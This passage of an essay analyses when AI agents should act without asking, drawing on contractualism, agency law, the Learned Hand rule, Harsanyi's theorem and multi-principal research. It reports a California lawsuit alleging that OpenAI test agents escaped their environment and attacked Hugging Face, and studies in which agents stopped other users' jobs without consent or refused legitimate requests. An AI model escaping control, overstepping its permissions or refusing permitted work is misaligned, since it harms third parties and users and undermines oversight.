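The app case has the same structure. If the agent knows which customer has the old phone, her expected loss of 5,000 is far greater than anyone's loss from waiting, and the agent should wait. If it knows only that one of the ten million customers has such a phone, each customer's expected loss is 0.0005 from the update and 0.001 from waiting, so on the ex ante view the agent should release the update. An agent could therefore weaken a victim's complaint by not finding out who the victim is.

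Frick has a partial answer. He considers a version of the vaccine case where an expensive test could identify the children who will die, and he justifies going ahead without the test on the grounds that there are reasonable limits on what we can spend on finding out. An agent can often look up a folder's owner in seconds, and then this justification doesn't apply. But Frick's answer doesn't help when nobody can identify the victim with reasonable expense or effort.

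*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for our ignorance of the facts. The folder is already either abandoned or in use, and the agent's 5% doubt reflects only what it doesn't know. There would be little or no objective chance to discount for, so the other team's complaint would keep nearly its full strength, and the agent would again have to ask almost every time. Rüger, however, doubts that objective chances exist at all.

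None of these theories supplies a number for the limit, but they do support some more modest conclusions. An agent should make quick and easy checks on who could be harmed before it treats that person as a statistic. It is reasonable to add up everyone's losses when they are losses of files, money or time and fall on people who also benefit from agents. For grave harm to someone who gains little or nothing, there is a good case for a limit that small conveniences can't outweigh, however many people enjoy them.

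### Agents' duties in law

US agency law, as set out in the Restatement, requires an agent to be loyal to its principal and follow the principal's lawful instructions. But an agent who commits a tort (a civil wrong such as negligently damaging someone's property) is liable to the person harmed, whether or not the principal is also liable. For example, according to Business Law Today, someone who negligently causes a car accident while driving for a company is personally liable to whoever was hurt.

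According to Saylor Academy, an agent is still liable for a tort that the principal directed, but does not have to repay the principal for any damages the principal pays. A user who tells a human assistant "I'll take the risk" can therefore change which of the two ultimately pays, but the other team can still sue the assistant.

Employers are also liable for torts their employees commit in the course of their work, and a principal who carelessly chooses, trains or supervises an agent is liable for the resulting harm. Open Casebook illustrates the second rule with a pizza company that knowingly hires a driver who likes to drive blindfolded. An operator that deploys an agent on shared folders knowing that it misjudges them is in a similar position.

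### The Learned Hand rule

Negligence law addresses how much care people owe to strangers, and one well-known answer is almost the same as the threshold rule. Judge Learned Hand gave it in his opinion for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947).

In January 1944, a tug was moving barges in New York Harbor when a group of them broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous evening and was still away 21 hours later. Nobody noticed the leak, and the barge sank with her cargo of flour, although nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame because the attendant was absent.

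Hand reasoned that an owner's duty to prevent injuries depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), how bad the resulting injury would be (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for failing to take a precaution if

B < PL

For an agent, the precaution is asking a question, so B is the burden of asking, c, and the probability of harm is the chance that the agent is wrong, 1 − p. Acting without asking is therefore negligent when c < (1 − p)L, which holds exactly when the agent's confidence is below the threshold.

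The important difference is in L. Hand stated the rule for injuries to others, since a loose barge endangers everything around it. He then applied it to the owner's claim for its own barge, reasoning that an owner who would have been liable to others should bear part of its own damage. In the storage example, a question costs the user and operator 3 units, while deleting at 95% confidence exposes the other team to an expected loss of 20, so deleting without asking would be negligent. The confidence threshold for deleting without asking is 0.9925 if L is only the other team's 400, and 0.9936 if it also includes the principals' losses.

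Hand also took the burden of precautions seriously. He wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the absence was excused. The court also did not blame the owner for harm that the attendant could not have prevented. The men moving the barges would have ignored his protests, so the owner could recover in full for the collision, but only two thirds of the loss from the sinking. Similarly, asking a user who doesn't know whose files are in a folder may not prevent any harm. The adequate precaution might be to ask the other team.

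The law lets agents serve their principals within limits, but setting those limits by this rule can still sacrifice one person to the convenience of millions, just as adding up everyone's losses can. In the app case, PL is 5,000. If the customers' delay counts as part of the burden, B is 10,000, so releasing the update is not negligent.

### Limits of the legal analogy

An AI agent can't be negligent the way a human assistant can. The Restatement defines an agent as a person, and an AI agent has no money to pay damages, so liability has to fall on the user, the operator or another company.

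A recent case shows how hard it can be to say whether the user or the developer is responsible for what an agent does. Perplexity's AI agent accessed customers' Amazon accounts at their request, and Amazon sued Perplexity under laws against unauthorised computer access. In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). It found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers, partly because the software passed screen information through the user's device. The ruling interpreted a computer-access statute, so it doesn't decide who is liable for a careless deletion. But if courts reasoned the same way about negligence, a stranger harmed by an agent might have a claim against a user who had no control over the agent's threshold for acting without asking.

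The analogy also weakens when money can't make up for the harm. A payment for the other team's 400 units of lost work could leave the team roughly as well off as before, but no payment can do that for someone who has died. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often cite compensation to justify allowing risky but useful activities. That justification is missing when the victim dies. The article also argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims of such activities should receive compensation at all. If a risk was in your interest beforehand, it is unclear on that view what you can complain about afterwards.

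### California's suit against OpenAI

Liability for negligence also depends on what someone could have foreseen. Hand thought it reasonable to expect careless work in a busy wartime harbour. Foreseeability is now at issue in a case about AI agents, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026.

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing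 other people's resources. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

If the allegations are right, the relevant probability is the one OpenAI could have estimated when it set up the tests, regardless of how confident the agents were in any particular step. The complaint also argues that people who rely on internet-connected systems should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. At a press conference, Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines", as Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

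The suit may not produce a ruling on negligence, however. Bonta claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and that the company misled the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since the attack. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling or a formal answer from OpenAI, so the claim of foreseeability remains an allegation.

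### What the user's answer leaves open

When an agent asks "Shall I delete this folder?" and the user says yes, the agent learns what the user wants. It may also learn something about whose folder it is, if the user knows. But if the folder belongs to another team, the user's answer does not give the agent that team's consent.

The Restatement's rules on consent make the same distinction. A principal can excuse an agent from duties of loyalty owed to that principal, but nothing in those rules lets the principal excuse harm to somebody else. Even for the principal's own consent to count, the agent must generally have disclosed the facts that would affect the principal's judgement, and the consent must cover a specific act or a type of act that the principal could expect. A user who clicks "yes" without knowing that the folder might be in use has arguably not accepted even their own share of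 the risk.

The user also cannot create the other team's consent by vouching for it. Under the Restatement, someone who only appears to have authority to act for a person can bind that person, but only if the appearance comes from something that person said or did. The agent has much more reason to rely on the user's answer if the other team has told everyone that the user manages its storage than if the user simply says "they won't mind".

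The same issue came up in Amazon's case against Perplexity. In March 2026, a district court found that Perplexity's access was probably unlawful even where customers had let the agent use their accounts, because Amazon had not agreed (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit later vacated the order on a different question, that of who had accessed Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The district court's point about permission is therefore at most suggestive.

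So even if the user says "I'll take the risk," the agent still has to decide whether to act or ask. If it remains 95% sure, deleting the folder exposes the other team to an expected loss of 20 units. If messaging the team and waiting a day for a reply would cause a combined loss of 5 units for everyone involved, the agent should send the message. If it can't reach the team, it can move the folder to the trash, or leave it alone and tell the user why.

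## Combining the losses of several parties

If several parties' losses count, an agent needs a rule that turns them into one threshold. The simplest rule multiplies each party's losses by a weight and adds the results.

### Weighting third parties' losses

The third-party weight, w, is how much a unit of loss to third parties counts against a unit of loss to the user or operator. In the storage example, a wrong deletion costs the two principals 70 units and the other team 400, while a question costs the principals 3 and the team nothing. The threshold is therefore

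1 − 3/(70 + 400w)

| w | Threshold | Acceptable risk of a wrong deletion | Choice at 97% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.957 | 1 in 23 | Delete |
| 0.1 | 0.973 | 1 in 37 | Ask |
| 1 | 0.994 | 1 in 157 | Ask |

An agent that is 97% sure switches from deleting to asking once w exceeds 0.075. So even an operator that cares about strangers only a tenth as much as it cares about itself and its users should want the agent to ask.

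The weight w doesn't change how the agent trades off one third party's losses against another's. In the app case, the ten million customers and the woman with diabetes are all third parties, so w multiplies both the 10,000 units lost by waiting and the expected 5,000 lost from a silenced alarm. If we ignore the principals' own losses, the agent releases the update at any positive weight.

A single weight also treats all kinds of loss alike. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) study agents that deal with outsiders on a principal's behalf. In one case, an agent is selling a car for \$15,000, and the owner would accept \$12,000 but wants to keep that secret. Every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer, so an agent with w = 1 would be indifferent to the price. Yet hardly anyone thinks a seller's agent wrongs the buyer by bargaining. The weight makes more sense for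 damage, such as lost files, than for the ordinary results of negotiation.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Why add losses up at all, instead of, say, minimising the largest one? The economist John Harsanyi published an influential argument for adding in 1955. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each person ranks risky prospects in line with expected utility theory.
- The group, or an impartial observer who ranks prospects on its behalf, does so too.
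- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. This is the ex ante Pareto principle.

Expected utility theory requires a consistent ranking of prospects that also satisfies two conditions set out in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Under independence, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which of them is better. Under continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B.

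Harsanyi proved that under these premises the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Two gambles on a fair coin show why. In the first, the user loses 10 on heads and the operator loses 10 on tails. In the second, both lose 10 on heads and neither loses anything on tails. Each person has an even chance of losing 10 in either gamble, so each is indifferent between them, and by the third premise the group must be indifferent too. Since the group follows expected utility theory, its loss when both people lose 10 must equal its loss when only the user does plus its loss when only the operator does. A rule with an extra penalty for unequal losses would favour the second gamble, although neither person prefers it.

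Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Ex post contractualists reject the third premise, since they choose the vaccine that paralyses a leg even though the other vaccine gives every child better prospects.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Harsanyi's results first won acclaim as pathbreaking, but the economist Amartya Sen later criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics. One of Sen's objections is that nobody can set the weights independently of the utility functions. A utility function describes how a person ranks gambles, and multiplying all its values by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose one analyst records the other team's loss as 400 and uses w = 0.1, while another records it as 40 and uses w = 1. Both get a threshold of 0.973, and we can't tell from the team's choices which analyst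 is treating it fairly.

A common unit therefore has to come from outside the theorem. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) assumes that each person's payoffs add up to the same total across the available options. A similar convention in the storage example would scale each party's worst loss to 1. A question would then be a loss of 0.1 for the user and 0.02 for the operator, a wrong deletion would be a total loss of 3, and the threshold would be 0.96. But this treats the user's embarrassing afternoon as equal to the other team's weeks of lost work. Money isn't neutral either, because a rich team will pay more than a poor one to avoid the same loss. Hours of work may be good enough for files and schedules within one company, but it is hard to think of a unit that covers both a slow app and a missed medical alarm.

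### Capping the harm to third parties

An operator could cap third parties' expected losses instead of weighting them. The agent then minimises its principals' losses, but only among options that keep the expected loss to third parties within the cap. Deleting the folder exposes the other team to an expected loss of (1 − p) × 400, so with a cap of 1 the agent needs a confidence of at least 0.9975 to delete it. Its principals' own threshold of 0.957 still applies, so a cap above about 17 would make no difference.

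A weight of about 2.8 also gives a threshold of 0.9975. But if the principals' loss from a question rises from 3 units to 30, as it might in the middle of the night, the weighted threshold drops to 0.975 while the capped one stays at 0.9975. The cap therefore protects the other team however much the agent's questions bother the principals, but it also doesn't change when waiting for an answer would seriously harm the user.

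Statisticians have used rules of this form since Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed their theory of hypothesis testing in the 1930s. A researcher fixes the highest acceptable chance of one error, such as declaring that a useless drug works, then picks the test that is least likely to miss a drug that works. To construct this test, the researcher ranks the possible results by how much more likely they would be if the drug worked than if it were useless, and counts results as evidence for the drug from the top of the list down until the chance of error reaches the limit.

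An agent with one overall cap for many decisions should work the same way. Suppose it has 100 folders to consider, each with the losses in the storage example. The saving in the table is the loss the principals avoid by not being asked, minus their own expected loss from a mistake.

| Confidence | Folders | Expected loss to other teams per deletion | Principals' saving per deletion | Saving per unit of expected loss to other teams |
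| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 50 | 0.4 | 2.93 | 7.3 |
| 99.5% | 30 | 2 | 2.65 | 1.3 |
| 98% | 20 | 8 | 1.60 | 0.2 |

With a cap of 1 on each deletion, the agent deletes the first 50 folders and asks about the rest. A cap of 100 on all the deletions together is looser. It allows the agent to delete the first 80 folders and two of the last 20, which raises the expected loss to other teams from 20 to 96. The overall cap works like a weight of 0.2, which puts the threshold at 98%. If the agent had more risky folders, the same cap would correspond to a higher weight.

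An overall cap also allows all the harm to fall on one team, which a separate cap for each person would prevent. In the app case, a cap of 1 per person would make the agent wait, but only if somebody knows which customer has the old phone. To protect the woman with diabetes even when nobody can identify her, an operator would also need to limit the chance that anyone suffers grave harm.

A Neyman–Pearson test needs no estimate of how many drugs are useless to limit how often useless drugs pass. But the agent's cap relies on the agent's own confidence, so an overconfident agent will exceed the cap while appearing to stay within it.

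### Who would set the cap

Decision theory doesn't determine what the cap should be, just as statistics doesn't determine the customary 5% limit on false positives. The operator is in the best position to configure a cap but benefits from a loose one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* contrasts two remedies for harm to outsiders, liability, which makes the actor bear the harm afterwards, and regulation, which constrains the action beforehand. A cap constrains the action beforehand, so someone who answers to both the operator and the outsiders should set it. That could be management if both are teams in the same company, but it would have to be a legislature or a regulator if they are strangers.

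*AI Agents and the Law* suggests training agents to be loyal to their principals except when an action would break the law. Somebody would still have to translate legal duties into numbers an agent can use.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, propose a formula in which the agent chooses, from the actions that an explicit policy permits, the one with the highest weighted sum of its users' utilities. They argue that in real deployments, authority should come from ownership, delegation and consent instead of seniority alone, and that users should be able to contest the agent's decisions. On that view, the team that owns a folder should have a say in the policy limit that protects it.

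Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on special cases of this formula. They fixed the weights and limits in advance, so the tests measure how well models follow a rule rather than how well they weigh people's interests. In one test, the model guarded confidential information, such as salaries, and had to answer authorised users and refuse everyone else. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting the information but only 60.4 for helping authorised users. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1. GLM-5.3, a model with downloadable weights, scored well on both, at 98.1 and 92.9.

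Li and Shi found a similar trade-off with agents that had to keep a principal's secrets from an outsider without refusing the principal's own requests. Nine of 13 models failed in fewer than a fifth of trials, but three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing legitimate requests. The researchers tried both a prompt with seven rules and additional training. Each reduced one kind of failure at the expense of the other. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes for its users.)

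Limits can also weaken over a conversation. In a test with simulated users, some of whom were trying to trick the model, Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting information fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. An operator that wants a firm cap should enforce it with a check outside the model, as Yang and colleagues recommend for access to confidential data.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

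So far everyone has shared one estimate, p, of the chance that the folder is abandoned. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes shared probabilities. When people's beliefs differ, even unanimous approval can be misleading.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end the country's traditional way of life, and the others because they expect it to bring a little more trade while leaving that way of life intact. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because people agree on the choice but have conflicting reasons for it. He argues that such agreement gives an outside body no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse.

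An agent could face the same problem if a user and a manager both told it to delete a folder. The user is 90% sure that the folder holds only duplicates, and would be upset to lose originals. The manager is 90% sure that it holds the only copy of an embarrassing report, and wants the report gone. If the folder holds only duplicates, deleting it would just draw attention to the report. Positive numbers here are gains.

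| Effect of deleting the folder | It holds duplicates | It holds the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the user | 10 | −20 |
| On the manager | −20 | 10 |

Each expects to gain 7 from the deletion (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20). Yet whatever the folder holds, one of them will gain 10 and the other will lose 20, so an agent that deletes it after both approve will leave them worse off by 10 in total. The agent could have learned this by asking each of them why they wanted the folder deleted.

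Mongin also discusses an impossibility theorem about an observer who combines the preferences of parties that differ in both their beliefs and their values. The observer must follow expected utility theory and respect the parties' unanimous preferences. If the observer must respect a preference only when every party holds it strictly, the observer must adopt one party's beliefs or one party's values. If this requirement also covers cases in which some parties are indifferent, no consistent rule exists. Most writers on the theorem respond by dropping the unanimity requirement.

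Agreement about the facts can mislead as well. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains mostly black balls, put it back, and tell nobody its color. Say one ball in ten is white. Someone who has drawn a white ball will think it 90% likely that exactly one of the two draws was white. If both people report this belief, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the belief they share is false. An agent that consults several people therefore needs to know what each has seen as well as what each concludes.

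### Agents that serve principals with different beliefs

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, worked out what an agent should do if its principals disagree about the facts and it must respect their unanimous preferences. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them and a whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each of them expects 27, so both prefer this to an even split.

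The paper's main theorem generalises the example. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for every principal, judged by that principal's own beliefs. Desai, Critch and Russell proved that, to follow such a policy, the agent must multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs assigned to everything the agent has observed so far. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, Alice's interests now count nine times as much as Bob's. When principals have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

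The researchers also tested the rule in a simulated grid. The first principal believed the agent's moves would always succeed, and the second believed they would fail a fifth of the time. Each wanted the agent to reach a different goal. The agent first headed for the second principal's goal, but turned towards the first principal's after eight successful moves, which had a probability of only about 17% (0.8⁸) under the second principal's beliefs. The second principal's expected reward then dropped sharply, and Desai and colleagues point out that a principal in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

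Mongin's argument challenges the premise of this theorem. Alice and Bob's bet gives them 30 units of value between them whatever the robot sees, whereas splitting the cake would give them 40. They agree to the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the sensors. Such a bet may still make sense for two companies that will build a shared agent only if each expects to benefit. It makes much less sense for third parties, who never agreed to a bet. The other team shouldn't lose protection for its files just because the user is better at predicting what the agent will see.

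### Exaggerated losses

The agent also needs figures for everyone's losses, and people who know how it will use them have a reason to exaggerate. If the other team claims a loss of 4,000 instead of 400, the threshold for the total rises from 0.9936 to 0.9993, and the team loses nothing because the user answers the questions. If the user claims a loss of 20 per question instead of 2, and the team is honest, the threshold falls to 0.955.

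Fickinger and colleagues study this problem with multi-principal assistance games. In an assistance game, an agent acts for a person whose payoffs it doesn't know at first. With several people, the agent learns from what they do and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, while each person wants it to favour their own. In one simulation, two people each demonstrated a route through a grid, and the agent inferred from both routes what to value. The second person did best by demonstrating an honest route when the two had similar aims, but could do better with a misleading one when their aims differed.

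A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows how hard it is to rule this out. If people can have any preferences at all, a rule that doesn't use chance and never rewards dishonesty must either let one person decide or restrict the choice to two outcomes. Acting and asking are two outcomes, so the parties could vote between them without anyone gaining by lying. But a vote ignores the size of people's losses. At 99% confidence, the user and the operator would vote to delete the folder and outvote the other team, even though asking has the lower total expected loss.

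Economists sometimes solve the problem by charging people for the effect of their reports on others. At 97% confidence, the principals would lose an expected 2.1 if the agent deleted the folder and 3 if it asked. If the other team's report makes the agent ask, it raises the principals' expected loss by 0.9, so the team pays 0.9. That is worth paying to avoid an expected loss of 12. The team would pay the same whether it claimed a loss of 400 or 4,000, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The drawback is that the team has to pay for protection from somebody else's agent.

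In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people have less reason to mislead an agent when their own actions have real consequences for them. If enough is at stake in what they do while the agent is watching, honesty is always their best strategy. By this reasoning, a team that spends hours backing up a folder gives better evidence of the folder's value than a team that writes a large number on a form.

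Exaggeration can also distort training. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied methods that train a model on several people's preferences. They proved that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But any method that never rewards dishonesty can also perform poorly, achieving as little as 1/k of the best possible result when there are k raters. As a compromise, they propose a method that uses medians to make dishonesty less rewarding under certain assumptions.

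Medians can help with reported losses too. If five people estimate the loss of a folder at 300, 350, 400, 450 and 40,000, the mean is 8,300 but the median is 400. The median works when everyone is estimating the same quantity. It would be unsuitable for combining different people's losses, because in the app case it would ignore the woman with diabetes.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

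A company could avoid combining losses inside one agent by giving each person their own agent and letting the agents work out together what to do. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared the two arrangements in *Worse Together*, using 77 scenarios and up to five models. Either a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had a separate agent that could message the other agents. All the users are the coordinator's principals, but a separate agent serves only its own user and the others are third parties.

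Groups did better with a coordinator in all four settings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them:

| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for code changes | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

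In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, and one user in each group had a particular request. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

These gaps may have causes other than agents caring only about their own users. With the shared budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. In the clinic, stricter instructions to book urgent patients raised the separate Opus 5 agents' success from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's.

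Some agents did harm other users directly. With the shared budget, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. A rule that only adds up losses might therefore encourage such interference, where a limit could forbid it. (A Claude model judged whether there was consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's.)

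The personal assistants failed for a simpler reason: they often acted without the user's request in view. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request, but the message was in view at that moment in only 47% to 67% of runs. In reruns of the failed Opus 5 runs, the agent honoured the request 73% of the time when checkout was blocked until it had read its messages, compared with 46% without the block. Reading what other people have already written doesn't interrupt them, so an agent should do that before deciding whether a question is worth asking.

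## Deciding when the costs are unknown

The threshold rule requires figures for the cost of a question, c, and the cost of a mistake, L, but an operator may only be able to guess at them. For example, someone who sets up a storage agent doesn't know whether the next folder holds old screenshots or a year of another team's research. One response is to have the agent estimate how likely it is to be right and leave someone else to decide how bad a mistake would be. In the 1950s, philosophers of science debated whether scientists can stay neutral in this way.

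### Rudner and Jeffrey

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses. No hypothesis is completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be morally. A manufacturer should be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. In statistics, Rudner said, researchers make this judgement when they choose a significance level, the chance of a false positive that they are willing to accept.

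Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Take the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The vaccine might be meant for children or for pet monkeys, and evidence that is good enough for monkeys may not be for children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both uses will therefore serve either the doctor or the vet badly. It would be better to give both the probability that the hypothesis is true and let each decide using the costs in their own case.

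Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 95%, he wrote, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, describes how later philosophers, such as Daniel Steel, developed the objection. Steel argued that a probability depends on data, background knowledge and models that somebody has to accept first. Karaca adds that people who build classifiers have to assign costs to different errors during training, such as missing a cancer or raising a false alarm, and that they can't learn those costs from the data. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Parker thinks that a similar argument about climate models exaggerates the influence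 of social values on estimates of uncertainty.

### Why an agent can't just report a probability

Suppose an agent tells its user, "I'm 95% sure this folder is abandoned. Shall I delete it?" The agent is following Jeffrey's advice to report its probability, but the report is also a question, and it interrupts the user as much as any other question would. A scientist's report usually goes to someone who wants it, whereas a user hands over a task partly to avoid being consulted. An agent that always reports its probability acts as if interruptions did no harm, while one that never does acts as if a mistake were no worse than a question. The agent can't avoid weighing these losses by doing nothing, because leaving the task undone is also a loss.

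The language model inside the agent could stay neutral if it passed its probability to a separate program that applied a threshold. This would help the operator, who could see and change the threshold, but somebody would still have to choose it. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, repeats the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's example of software that recognises human shapes. People would tolerate more errors from it if it switched on an office light than if it steered a car away from pedestrians. The software's developer can leave the choice of threshold to the carmaker, who then has to make it.

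In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, Steele (2012) agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion on practical grounds for scientists who advise policymakers. An agent is even less able to stay neutral than an adviser, because it also carries out the decision.

Jeffrey mentioned another option, that the scientist make a separate decision in each case. An agent can do this by applying a strict threshold to shared folders and a looser one to the user's own. But it then needs a value of L for each kind of folder, and the operator doesn't know those values.

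### Averaging the costs

Suppose a question costs 2 and a mistake costs L, which is either 10 or 1,000. The confidence threshold for acting is 0.8 if L is 10 and 0.998 if L is 1,000. So an agent that is less than 80% sure should ask whatever L is, and one that is more than 99.8% sure should act. The decision depends on L only if the agent's confidence is between those two figures.

If the two values of L are equally likely, the average loss from a mistake is 505. The expected loss from acting is then (1 − p) × 505, and the threshold is 1 − 2/505, or about 0.996.

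An operator might average the two thresholds, which gives 0.899. This can easily happen by accident, when one colleague recommends 80%, another recommends 99.8%, and the operator picks the midpoint. Suppose an agent is 90% sure. If L is 10, acting has an expected loss of 1, which is 1 less than the cost of asking. If L is 1,000, acting has an expected loss of 100, which is 98 more than the cost of asking. If the two values of L are equally likely, the agent should clearly ask, but it would act because 90% is above the averaged threshold.

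The averages differ because the expected loss is proportional to L, while the threshold depends on 1/L. Averaging the thresholds gives the same answer as assuming that L is 19.8, which gives almost no weight to a possible loss of 1,000. When c is known and L is not, averaging thresholds always gives a threshold that is too low.

Chow's convention of setting L to 1 makes this mistake easier. A question's cost of 2 then becomes 0.2 when a mistake costs 10 and 0.002 when a mistake costs 1,000. The average of those is 0.101, which again gives a threshold of 0.899. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (Wang and Tang, 2012) similarly criticizes an earlier method that rescales every estimate so that one of the costs equals 1. The ratio of c to L is enough when both are known, but an agent weighing several possible values also needs their actual sizes.

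The agent should also base the odds on the cases where it is wrong. Suppose half the folders are personal, with an L of 10, and half are shared, with an L of 1,000, and the agent can't tell them apart. If nine in ten of its mistakes involve shared folders, the average L of its mistakes is 901, and the threshold is 0.9978.

One objection to averaging is that an operator who doesn't know L may not know the odds either, and there is more than one way to spread the odds evenly. If every figure from 10 to 1,000 is equally likely, the average is 505. If L is as likely to fall between 10 and 20 as between 20 and 40, and so on up the range, the average is about 215 and the threshold is 0.991. Both assumptions are reasonable when L is unknown, but an agent using the second accepts more than twice as much risk.

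### Minimax regret

An agent can decide without odds by minimising its largest possible regret. Regret is the loss from the agent's choice minus the loss from the choice it would have made if it had known L. The table gives the figures for an agent that is 99% sure.

| Choice | Expected loss if L is 10 | Expected loss if L is 1,000 | Regret if L is 10 | Regret if L is 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
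| Act | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Ask | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 0 |

The largest regret is 8 from acting and 1.9 from asking, so the agent should ask.

The same reasoning gives a threshold when L could be anywhere between a minimum, Lmin, and a maximum, Lmax. The regret from acting is largest when L is at its maximum, where it equals (1 − p)Lmax − c. The regret from asking is largest when L is at its minimum, where it equals c − (1 − p)Lmin. Acting is at least as good when

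(1 − p)Lmax − c ≤ c − (1 − p)Lmin

Collecting the terms in 1 − p gives:

p ≥ 1 − 2c/(Lmin + Lmax)

For L between 10 and 1,000, the minimax regret threshold is 1 − 4/1,010, or 0.996. This matches the figure from averaging at even odds because both rules use the midpoint of the range, 505. When the odds are uneven, the two rules give different thresholds. If a loss of 1,000 has only a one in ten chance, the average L is 109 and the averaging threshold falls to 0.982, but minimax regret still gives 0.996 because it doesn't use the odds, even when the operator knows something about them.

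Minimax regret is also odd because an option the agent doesn't choose can change its choice between the others. At 99.7% confidence, the largest regret is 1 for deleting the folder and 1.97 for asking, so the agent deletes it. Suppose it could also make a permanent backup first. This has an expected loss of 3 if L is 10, but only 0.5 if L is 1,000, because people would want a backup of such valuable files anyway. The largest regrets are then 2.5 for deleting, 1.97 for asking and 2.97 for making the backup. The agent now asks because of a backup it won't make, which seems hard to justify.

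### The worst case

The most cautious approach is to assume that L is 1,000, which gives a threshold of 0.998. Wang and Tang study this approach for classifiers when experts disagree about costs, or when people will use the same classifier in different circumstances. They look for the classifier with the smallest worst-case total cost across all the estimates. If one estimate is at least as high as every other for every kind of error, as 1,000 is here, only that estimate affects the choice.

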